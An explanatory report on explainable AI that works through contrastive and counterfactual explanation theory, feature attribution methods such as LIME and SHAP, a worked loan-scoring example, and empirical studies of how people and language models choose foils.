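# Contrastive, counterfactual, case-based, contextual and scientific explanations, and how well they transfer to AI systems

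## What is an explanation, and what is there to explain in a machine learning system?

An explanation is an answer to a question, usually a "why" question. Philosophers call what needs explaining the *explanandum*, and what someone offers to explain it the *explanans*. When an engineer attributes a bridge's collapse to a corroded bolt, the collapse is the explanandum and the bolt is the explanans. The engineer is the explainer, and the person who asked is the listener, or "explainee" in much of the literature. The word "explanation" can mean either the answer or the activity of explaining. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) divides that activity into the mental work of finding causes and choosing among them, and the social work of communicating the result to someone else.

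Explainable AI is AI research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Its explanandum is usually a model or one of the model's outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, gives the example of a neural network that classifies an image. The classification is the explanandum, and a heatmap that highlights the important parts of the image is the explanans.

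Explanations also vary in completeness. An everyday explanation partly answers why one particular thing happened. A scientific explanation appeals to laws, causes, mechanisms or tested evidence, and in its fullest form would give the entire causal chain, which hardly anyone needs. The causes of any physical event run back to the Big Bang, as Miller points out, yet most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observe in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people who call for explanations of AI mostly want the everyday sort. They ask how a certain model works or why it gave a certain result, and answering them doesn't require a general law of nature.

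### A model and an applicant

A machine learning model is a function that takes in features describing a case and returns an output, such as a price, a label or the next word of a text. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the function's internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. If the output is one of a few classes, the model is a classifier, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another.

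An invented lender will serve as the running example. Its model scores applicants on three features, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years in the job

The lender refuses applicants who score below 12, sends those who score from 12 to just under 20 to a human officer, and approves those who score 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and 3 years in her job. Her score is 20 − 12 + 6 = 14, so her case goes to the officer. This model has two decision boundaries, at scores of 12 and 20. The applicant is 2 points above the first and 6 points below the second.

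Anyone with the formula can check this result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A neural network can contain millions of weights or more, and the effect of each depends on the others, so listing them would not help a reader understand the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who calls such systems opaque because the person affected by a classification rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it came about. By that standard, even the loan model is opaque to the applicant if the lender keeps the formula secret.

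### One output, the whole model, or the world

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why an application went to an officer, while a global explanation covers the whole model, such as how the lender scores people. In the loan model the two hardly differ, because an extra thousand of debt lowers every applicant's score by the same 0.8 points. They differ more in complicated models, where a feature that matters a great deal across all cases may not matter in a given case, and vice versa (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*).

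An explanation of a model does not answer a question about the world, such as why people with heavy debts miss payments. The central complaint of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) about the field is that methods that reveal which variables a model associates with its outputs leave users believing they have learned why something happens. The difference is clear in a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, which sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism and got 94% of unseen test posts right. Its output depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This explanation of the classifier was true and valuable, since it showed that the accuracy would not carry over to other texts. Nobody would mistake it for an explanation of atheism, but it is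 much easier to mistake an explanation of a model that predicts default for an explanation of why people in debt default.

Ribeiro and colleagues found those words with LIME, a method of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in an output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching features on and off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights of that sum are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, starts from the average output and measures how the expected output changes as each feature becomes known. The order in which features become known can affect the result, so SHAP averages over all orders, as Shapley values do in game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the average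 output and the actual one. For a linear model with independent features, each share is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 44, a debt of 10 and 4 years in the job, and so scores 22. Our applicant's shares are −2 for income, −4 for debt and −2 for years, which bring the score down to 14. The same model would give the same applicant different shares if they were measured against a different average.

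### How the borrowing began

Computer scientists had built explanation features into expert systems, an earlier generation of AI programs, decades before LIME. When interest in explanation revived in the 2010s, most researchers relied on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. Miller and two colleagues checked 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four of them cited relevant social science, and only one built a model on it. Miller worried that the people who understand these models best are badly placed to judge what will make sense to anyone else.

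He tried to close the gap with his own survey, first circulated in 2017. He reviewed more than 250 works from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew out four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know. First, people's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually means why it happened (the fact) instead of something else they have in mind (the foil). Our applicant may want to know why she was sent to an officer instead of being approved or, if she had feared the worst, instead of being refused. Second, explanations are selected. People pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Third, people prefer causes to probabilities. Hearing that most people with her profile go to an officer would not satisfy the applicant much unless she also heard what in the profile sent them there.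 Fourth, explanations are social. The explainer transfers knowledge to the listener and fits it to what the listener already seems to believe.

All this describes what people ask for and accept from each other. An explanation with these features may not be true of a machine. The finding about biased selection gives some reason for caution, because a system that chooses causes the way people do may also copy their biases.

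Mittelstadt and colleagues called law, cognitive science, philosophy and the social sciences the "explanation sciences". They argued that the word "explanation" had a relatively well-defined technical meaning in these fields, and that machine learning had "essentially re-purposed" it. In explainable AI, they wrote, it had mostly come to mean a simplified approximation of a complex function, which they considered closer to a scientific model than to the explanations people give each other. They wanted methods that produce contrastive, selective and interactive explanations, so that people could question and contest decisions.

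The charge fairly describes the research, but it is less clear that the older fields had a settled meaning to lose. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) lists several rival accounts from the philosophy of science alone. On one, an explanation deduces the event from general laws. On another, it describes a mechanism. Pragmatists deny that any one kind of explanation is ideal in every context. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, concludes that the word covers several different requests. A developer looking for a bug and a customer asking about her data need different things, and each kind of answer needs its own standard of success. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some authors distinguishing "interpretability" from "explainability" and others using them interchangeably.

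### Five types of explanation

In *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) list nine types of explanation that they found in the literature while designing AI assistants for health care. They pair each type with a question a clinician might ask. This report covers five of the nine. The table gives shortened versions of the clinicians' questions, each with an equivalent question from the loan applicant.

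| Type | A clinician's question | The applicant's question |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Why this new drug over the one I usually prescribe? | Why did my case go to an officer instead of straight to approval? |
| Counterfactual | Would the plan be the same if the patient had a high cardiovascular risk? | Would I get the loan if I owed less? |
| Case-based | In what other situations has the system recommended this? | What happened to earlier applicants like me? |
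| Contextual | What in the wider situation prompted this advice now? | Did anything count besides my three figures? |
| Scientific | What is the biological basis for the advice? | What evidence ties debt to missed payments? |

The other four are everyday, simulation-based, statistical and trace-based explanations. A trace-based explanation records the steps a system took. *Explanation Ontology*, a later paper by Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, extends the list to fifteen. The six additions, which the project's online catalogue credits to Zhou and colleagues, cover topics such as fairness, safety and who is responsible for a system.

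The types overlap. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that an earlier customer with the same debt and years in the job, but an income of 52, was approved. This explanation cites an earlier case, contrasts approval with referral, and implies a counterfactual, since an income of 52 would lift her own score to exactly 20. Chari and colleagues expect most explanations to be mixtures of this kind. The terms overlap as well. Miller describes foils as "counterfactual cases", but it is clearer to keep "foil" for an alternative outcome and "counterfactual" for a supposed change in a cause or an input. "Scientific" is also ambiguous, because a scientific explanation can be about the world, as when the clinician asks about biology, or about the model, as when a researcher takes a neural network apart.

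### True of the model, useful to the listener

Any type of explanation can be judged on whether it is true of the model and whether it helps the person who receives it. Yao points out that these can be judged separately, using the example of Newtonian physics, which teachers start with because students understand it, even though it is not strictly accurate. Some definitions require both. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) counts a model as explainable only if there is an account of it that is accurate, that its audience can understand, and that serves its purpose.

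An explanation that is true to the model is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, require that it accurately represent the model's behaviour on a particular input. These definitions differ slightly, because two systems can behave identically but produce their outputs by different processes. A table listing the score of every possible applicant would behave just like the loan formula, but it would look up each score instead of computing it.

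Even when an explanation only has to account for a system's behaviour, researchers have several ways to measure how well it does so, and these measures can conflict. Suppose a spam filter flags any message containing "prize" or "winner", and an explanation cites "prize" as the reason it flagged a message containing both. The filter still flags the message when "prize" is the only word left, so the explanation passes a test called sufficiency. But it fails another test, comprehensiveness, because the filter also flags the message when only "prize" is removed, since "winner" remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on the setting, and work through the example of the notices that US lenders must by law send to people they turn down.

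Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation simpler than its model can be completely faithful, since it leaves information out, so they prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers one practical way to measure that degree, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, someone who knows that each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.8 points can work out that our applicant would score 18 with a debt of 10 thousand, and would still go to the officer.

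An explanation is useful if it helps the listener do something better, such as catch the model's mistakes or contest a decision; it is not enough for it to convince her. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether a language model's answers were correct. Participants accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer and lowest when it gave the points for and against.

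Experiments like this are uncommon, and most claims that an explanation method helps people have not been tested on people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because their search only identified studies that mentioned human testing in the title or abstract. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which put the share at about one in five.

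An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its output depended on. In fact, it highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the output depended on.

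Experiments have also found the opposite failure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of studies in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the model's coefficients, which are about as faithful as an explanation can be, while others saw a black box. People who saw the coefficients of a model with only two features were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. People who saw coefficients were also worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, and two further experiments support this. Participants who made their own estimate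 before seeing the model corrected its mistakes better, and when a note on the screen pointed out the odd layouts, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

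## Why this output rather than another?

A contrastive explanation can avoid overloading people with information by answering only the question they have in mind. It leaves out whatever would have been the same for the fact and the foil. Miller thought contrast was perhaps the most important of his four findings for people who build explainable systems.

### The bank robber and the apple

In the best-known example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers that banks are where the money is. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 to show that the same words can express two different questions. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sutton's answer was true but no use to the priest, because it explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

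*Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) reviews the debate that grew out of such examples. Bas van Fraassen made a similar point in 1980 with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It could mean why he ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate it rather than another fruit, or why Adam rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" answers the first question but not the second, and it answers the third only for someone who knows that Satan was not hungry. Van Fraassen called the fact and its alternatives the contrast class. In his view, a why-question has no definite meaning until the context determines both the contrast class and what sort of answer would be relevant.

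The contrast also determines which of an event's many causes people mention. Germund Hesslow argued in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that people who single out a cause are comparing the event with other cases, and choose a cause that sets it apart from them. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They may agree about all the causes, but the peasant is comparing this year with years when the rains came, and the official is comparing India with other countries that had a drought but no famine.

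### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton turned this idea into a rule called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed it and Jones didn't. The rule closely resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a scientist compares two cases that differ in only one relevant respect and infers that this difference is a cause.

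The word "counterpart" addresses a problem in an earlier proposal by David Lewis, who suggested citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University in Australia in 1979, rather than to Oxford, by saying that Monash had invited him. If Oxford had also invited him, Monash's invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would fail the difference condition, because Oxford's invitation would be its counterpart.

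Lipton admitted that his rule was too simple. Two cases usually differ in several ways, some of which favour the fact and some the foil, and the rule does not determine which differences to mention. It also works best when there are two actual cases to compare, but someone who asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell is asking about only one thermometer. Even someone who asks about Smith and Jones, he thought, usually wants to know what would have been different about Smith if Smith had stayed healthy. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself, but nobody can run it, so people use Jones as a stand-in.

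Anyone with access to a machine learning model, however, can run that experiment by changing one feature of the input, keeping the rest fixed and running the model again. In this respect the theory suits models better than it suits the people and events philosophers wrote it for.

### Is contrast anything new?

Some philosophers deny that contrastive questions need their own theory. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "P rather than Q" means only "P and not Q", so explaining both halves explains the contrast. David-Hillel Ruben's version adds that P prevented Q by happening. If either is right, builders of AI systems don't need to account for foils separately, because a good ordinary explanation of an output would already cover every contrast.

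The dispute is over whether explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining the fact on its own. As Gijsbers recounts, Lipton argued that it can. In his example, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to see *Jumpers*, since he could have stayed at home. On Temple's account this is impossible, because an explanation of the contrast would have to include an explanation of the fact. John Carroll, defending Temple's side, replied that the preference does explain the visit. Gijsbers finds this hard to believe, and imagines a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. This explains why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

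Lipton also argues that changing the foil can turn a good answer into a bad one. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs unusually well. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Temple's account cannot accommodate this difference. On that account, we explain Johnson's victory and then add that it ruled out everyone else's, so the same explanation should work for every rival.

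Ordinary theories of explanation can survive these arguments if they treat the foil as background information. Christopher Hitchcock proposed that the question about the plays means "why did he see *Jumpers*, given that he saw one of the two?" A preference for *Jumpers* is enough to answer that. Gijsbers concludes that the two sides have little left to argue about. In his view, contrastive explanations are fragments of a complete explanation, which nobody ever gives and which would list everything that made a difference.

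This seems right, and for a simple model the complete explanation exists. The lender's formula contains the answer to every contrastive question about its scores. The foil determines which part of that explanation the applicant needs, without changing what is true of the model. Contrast therefore mostly affects how useful an explanation is, although a method can still get the chosen part wrong.

### Two questions about one loan

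The loan applicant scored 14 and went to an officer. She might ask why she was not approved, or why she was not refused. One simple way to find what made the difference is to remove each term of the formula in turn and see what the score becomes.

| Term removed | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Officer |
| Debt | 26 | Approval |
| Income | −6 | Refusal |
| Years in the job | 8 | Refusal |

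Only removing the debt term leads to approval, so debt explains why she was referred rather than approved. There are two candidate explanations for why she was referred rather than refused, because removing either her income or her three years in the job would have put her below the refusal line. Lipton left this problem of several differences open, and the formula cannot solve it, so the lender needs another rule for choosing what to cite. It could cite the larger contribution, which is income, the cause that is more unusual among its applicants, or both, and each answer would be true of the model.

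The example also shows why it helps to distinguish foils from counterfactuals. Approval is a foil, and "if she had no debt" is a counterfactual. One foil can have many counterfactuals, since a higher income would also have brought approval. A counterfactual can also lead to a foil that nobody asked about. Her score is closer to refusal than to approval, so a program searching for the smallest change in her figures that would alter the outcome might report that, on an income of 35 thousand, she would have scored 11.5 and been refused. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why she missed approval.

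The distinction is less clear when a model has only two outputs. Suppose the lender dismisses its officers and refuses everyone who scores below 20, including the applicant. The only foil is now approval, so "Why was I refused?" and "Why was I refused rather than approved?" become the same question, and any change that alters the outcome leads to approval. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) note that people often conflate the two kinds of explanation, which are distinct when there are more than two classes but much less so when there are two. Much research on explanation uses two-class models, which may be one reason people still confuse them.

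### Turning the foil into a calculation

Miller gave formal definitions in a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2021), using structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. He distinguished two contrastive questions. The first is why a single case had one outcome rather than another that did not occur, such as why an applicant got a referral rather than an approval. The second is why two actual cases had different outcomes, such as why one applicant got a referral when another got an approval.

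The answer to either question is a pair of settings of the same variables. One setting holds in the actual case and is part of a cause of the fact. The other is part of a cause of the foil, either in a supposed situation or in the second actual case, depending on the question. Miller builds in the difference condition by requiring the two settings to differ on every variable the answer mentions. For our applicant, one answer to the first question is the pair "debt of 15, debt of 5", since a debt of 5 thousand would have given her a score of 22. For the second question, if the lender compares her with the earlier customer who had the same debt and years in the job but an income of 52, the pair is "income of 40, income of 52".

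#### Subtracting one score from another

Most classifiers with several classes compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest. To explain why the output was P rather than Q, researchers can apply feature attribution to the difference between the two scores instead of to P's score alone. In many neural networks this difference has a direct meaning, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the model gives to the two classes:

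score(P) − score(Q) = ln(probability of P / probability of Q)

Suppose a simple image classifier adds up the following contributions for a picture of a teapot.

| Feature | Teapot | Vase | Watering can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Spout | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Total score | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary attribution attributes the output "teapot" mainly to the round body, which contributes 3 of the 5 points. But the round body supports "vase" just as strongly, so subtracting the "vase" score from the "teapot" score cancels it out, and the spout accounts for the whole difference of 3. With "watering can" as the foil, the spout cancels out and the round body accounts for the difference. In both cases, features that support the two classes equally cancel out, as the difference condition requires.

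Foils matter even more for language models, which in effect choose among tens of thousands of classes, one for each word (or part of a word) that could come next. Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig made an early attempt to deal with this in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). In one of their examples, a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A single attribution for "barking" mixes together all the reasons for the choice: it is the right form of the verb, dogs do it, and people want it to stop. Asking about one foil at a time separates these reasons. "Dog" is the natural answer to why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" is the natural answer to why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

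Yin and Neubig adapted three existing attribution methods to explain the difference between a model's scores for two candidate words. Two used gradients, which measure how strongly a score responds to small changes in the input, and the third erased words and observed the effect. They tested the results on sentences where grammar determines the right word, such as a verb that must agree with its subject. The contrastive versions picked out the deciding word better than the ordinary ones. People who saw contrastive explanations were also better at predicting which of two words the model would choose. This prediction test is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the grammar test, because a model can choose the right verb without relying on the subject. The models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, were small by present standards.

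#### Smallest sets of features

Another group of methods looks for the smallest sets of features whose change would alter the predicted class. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath et al., 2026) gives the standard definitions. Let M be a model that assigns class k to an input v.

- An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the output: every input that agrees with v on those features also gets class k.
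- A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can alter the output: some input that agrees with v on all the *other* features gets a class other than k.

In both cases the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would do. Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, because otherwise changing only features outside the abductive explanation could alter the output it is supposed to guarantee.

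The definition of the contrastive explanation requires only "a class other than k", so despite its name, the explanation has no particular foil. If features can only be present or removed, the loan model has three such explanations for our applicant: debt, income and years in the job. Removing debt changes the outcome to approval, while removing either of the others changes it to refusal, but the definition puts all three on one list. This is easy to fix by replacing "other than k" with the name of the foil. The list for approval then contains only debt, and the list for refusal contains income and years in the job.

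Canizales and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers, using recognisable concepts instead of pixels. They find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "harbour", erase it, and check whether the class changes. In one of their examples, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the output "ship", which would alert a user that the model may be relying on the scenery. Two things limit how faithful such results can be. Erasing one concept may also change the strength of others, so the test may not isolate the intended concept. The researchers also rely on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original class, which spares them from checking every combination of concepts. They report evidence for this assumption.

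#### Explanations in logic

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, build the foil into the definition of an explanation. They start from a logical description of a case and ask why it has property P but not property Q. An answer has three parts: one that accounts for P, one that would account for Q, and one that the two accounts share. They prefer the shortest answer and break ties by choosing the one with the largest shared part. In an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" could only belong in the shared part, because it separates both animals from crows but not from each other.

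An answer of this form to the loan applicant might be: "For someone with an income of 40 and three years in the job, a debt of 15 leads to an officer, and a debt of 7.5 or less leads to approval." This is more informative than "debt" alone, because she learns from the shared part when the difference in debt decides the outcome. Geibinger and colleagues show that their approach includes a version of the smallest-set explanations as a special case, and that finding the best answer is very hard computationally, even in the simplest kind of logic.

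*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adapts Lipton's rule to description logics, which many medical and other databases use to classify things. In its example, a company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes or works in AI counts as an expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified. Alice publishes on machine learning, Bob publishes on pure mathematics, and the company hires Alice. A conventional program would answer "why Alice?" by listing the rules and facts that led to her being hired. It would answer "why not Bob?" with something that would have got him the job, such as work in AI. Bob would then have to compare her publications with his missing work experience. Mahmood and colleagues instead look for answers to the two questions that have as much in common as possible, so that Bob learns that she publishes on an AI topic and he does not. Their method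 can also compare two categories for the same person, as when Bob asks why the database classes him as a theorist rather than an AI expert.

In these systems an explanation can be exactly true, because it cites the rules the program follows. A neural network does not come with such rules, so someone has to translate it into logic first, and the explanation is then only as faithful as the translation.

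#### Comparing two images

A group at the University of Bamberg instead compares actual cases, much as people compare Smith with Jones. In *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), the researchers trained a network to tell teapots from vases. To explain why the network classified an image as a teapot, they find the most similar vase in its internal representation. They list the concepts that contributed to each classification and delete those that both images share. The remaining concepts complete the sentence "a teapot rather than a vase because it contains these and lacks those".

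A person would probably just mention the spout. The Bamberg explanations were far longer. The median explanation had about 17 concepts even when the researchers kept only the most relevant ones, and about 100 with the least relevant ones. The researchers measured the explanations' length and whether it stayed the same when an image was rotated or blurred by noise. Neither measure shows whether removing the spout would change the network's output to "vase", or whether anyone finds the explanations helpful.

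### The comparison hidden in LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP, the two attribution methods from the loan and newsgroup examples, depend on a comparison even though the user does not specify a foil. They can only assign a feature a share of the output relative to a baseline, an input in which that feature is absent or different. LIME uses altered copies of the input as the baseline, and SHAP uses the average case. The baseline is a counterfactual input, and its output acts as an unstated foil.

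The applicant's shares were −2 for income, −4 for debt and −2 for years when measured against the lender's average applicant, whose score of 22 is enough for approval. These shares help explain why she missed approval, because they show how she fell short of an applicant who got it, but they don't explain why she was not refused, because they are all negative and nothing appears to count in her favour.

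Now suppose the lender compares her with a refused applicant who has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and 3 years in the job, and who scores 5. Her shares become +5 for income, +4 for debt and 0 for years. Her debt, which counted most against her before, now counts in her favour. Both explanations are faithful, because her debt is higher than the average applicant's and lower than the refused applicant's. A notice that listed only "debt: −4" would leave out that she was being compared with the average applicant.

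The removal test also had a hidden baseline, because removing a term sets that feature to zero. If the lender replaces her figures with average ones, no single replacement gets her approved. Her score becomes 16 with an average income, 18 with an average debt and 16 with an average number of years. She reaches 20 only if her debt and one of the other two are average. Every minimal set of changes that gets her approved still includes debt, but changing debt alone is no longer enough. An explanation that names the foil but not the baseline is therefore incomplete.

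### Who supplies the foil?

The easiest solution is to let the person asking the question name the foil, but people rarely do. Buçinca and colleagues found that existing methods either assume someone has already provided a foil or use the class closest to the model's output. The closest class is convenient for the programmer but may not be what the listener expected.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out which foil someone else has in mind. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions, which made 15 vignettes. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks "Why did Sally open the window?" For each vignette participants chose among three options, which might differ in who acted, what they did or how they did it. The researchers divided 200 people into four groups, and each group answered a different question:

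- 51 people chose what the questioner meant, and so chose the foil;
- 49 people, who did not know what happened, chose what could happen next (prior expectation);
- 48 people chose the alternative closest to what happened (closeness);
- 52 people chose what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

The researchers then compared how often each group picked each of the 45 options. Foil choices correlated at .82 with hindsight expectation, .62 with closeness and .58 with prior expectation. Hindsight expectation on its own accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in foil choices, while each of the others accounted for roughly a third.

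Hindsight and prior expectation correlated at .86, so the study cannot separate them completely. The researchers use a version of the window scenario to show how an event can make the two differ by changing what people regard as the alternative. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, it seems that she wanted to cool the room, and the obvious alternative is that *she* could have turned on the air conditioning.

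These results are only indirect evidence against using the closest class as a default foil. The participants judged people's everyday actions, chose from alternatives the researchers had written, and had no tone of voice to go by. No study of this kind has shown which alternative people have in mind when they question a classifier. An applicant who asks about a referral may be thinking of what the lender told her friend last week.

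Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, with 50 samples for each question. They counted how often a model's most frequent choice of foil matched the most frequent human choice:

| Model | Matches out of 15 vignettes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

With three options per vignette, random guessing would produce about 5 matches, so the two smaller models did little or no better than chance. The two larger ones often found the right foil, but the distribution of their choices differed from the human one far more than two halves of the human sample differed from each other. The models' foils were also not reliably related to their own answers about what could have happened instead. The researchers suggest that people who ask a chatbot "why" questions may need to state the foil. That is sensible advice, but the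 evidence for it is limited, because the newest of the four models dates from 2025 and all of them had to answer with a single letter, which gave them no room to reason.

#### Predicting what people would have chosen

A system can choose the foil by predicting what the person would have decided without its help, rather than working it out from the question. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by asking participants to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable, including its intensity, its benefits and the option of doing it indoors in a group. In the contrastive explanation, the participant reads that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that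 pilates does more for flexibility.

To produce these explanations, the researchers fitted one scoring formula to an exercise expert's choices and another to ordinary people's choices. They used the second formula to pick the foil, which was the exercise people were most likely to choose apart from the AI's suggestion. They then scored both exercises with the expert's weights and subtracted one set of contributions from the other, as in the teapot example. GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

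The analysis covered 628 participants in five conditions. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without AI help, then five more alone. The last five measured what they had learned. The percentages below account for how well each person did at the start.

| Help during the 14 middle tasks | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
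| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = .02), though the effect was fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. Their advantage over people who saw random foils was only marginally significant (p = .09), so the experiment gives better evidence for combining a contrast with a predicted foil than for predicting the foil in particular. The researchers point out that a random exercise from the list was often a reasonable choice. A good foil might matter more in medicine, where a random treatment would usually be absurd.

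Surprisingly, the participants' own answers did not make better foils, even though they showed exactly what each person had in mind. Explanations that used these answers did not produce significantly more learning than one-sided explanations. This may be partly because participants who already agreed with the AI had nothing to contrast, so they received a one-sided explanation. People who had to answer first and then read why the AI's choice was better also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the predicted foil from the start.

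Contrastive explanations improved people's learning, but not their decisions while they had the AI's help. People were right 56% of the time with a predicted foil and 58% with one-sided explanations, a difference that was not significant. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. The study's design made the AI's errors hard to catch. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and whenever it suggested a wrong exercise, the foil was a less popular wrong exercise. The explanation therefore gave reasons for choosing one wrong exercise over another. Those reasons came from the expert's weights, but the mistaken suggestion came from the formula for ordinary people, so the explanation could not faithfully describe how the mistake arose. The researchers want to know whether people would follow the AI less often if the foil were the better choice.

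## What do counterfactuals explain in philosophy, law and psychology?

Telling the loan applicant that her debt kept her from approval implies that she would have got the loan if she had owed less. The lender can test this on its formula, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner. Philosophers and lawyers still use such counterfactuals to decide what caused what, so they have had to work out what makes a counterfactual true. Psychologists have studied which alternatives people imagine.

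### The closest world without the cause

In 1748 David Hume wrote that without the cause, the effect "never had existed". Philosophers did little with this idea for two centuries because they had no clear account of what makes statements about unrealised possibilities true. In *Causation*, David Lewis (1973) used an account based on possible worlds, which are complete ways everything could have been. On this account, "if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred" is true if some world with neither C nor E is more like the actual world than any world with E but not C.

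Similarity between worlds depends on how much of their history matches and on how badly one breaks the other's laws of nature. If those laws are deterministic, the present could differ only if the whole past had differed too, or if something had broken a law. Lewis preferred a small violation, or "miracle", just before the event in question, because it leaves nearly all of the past unchanged.

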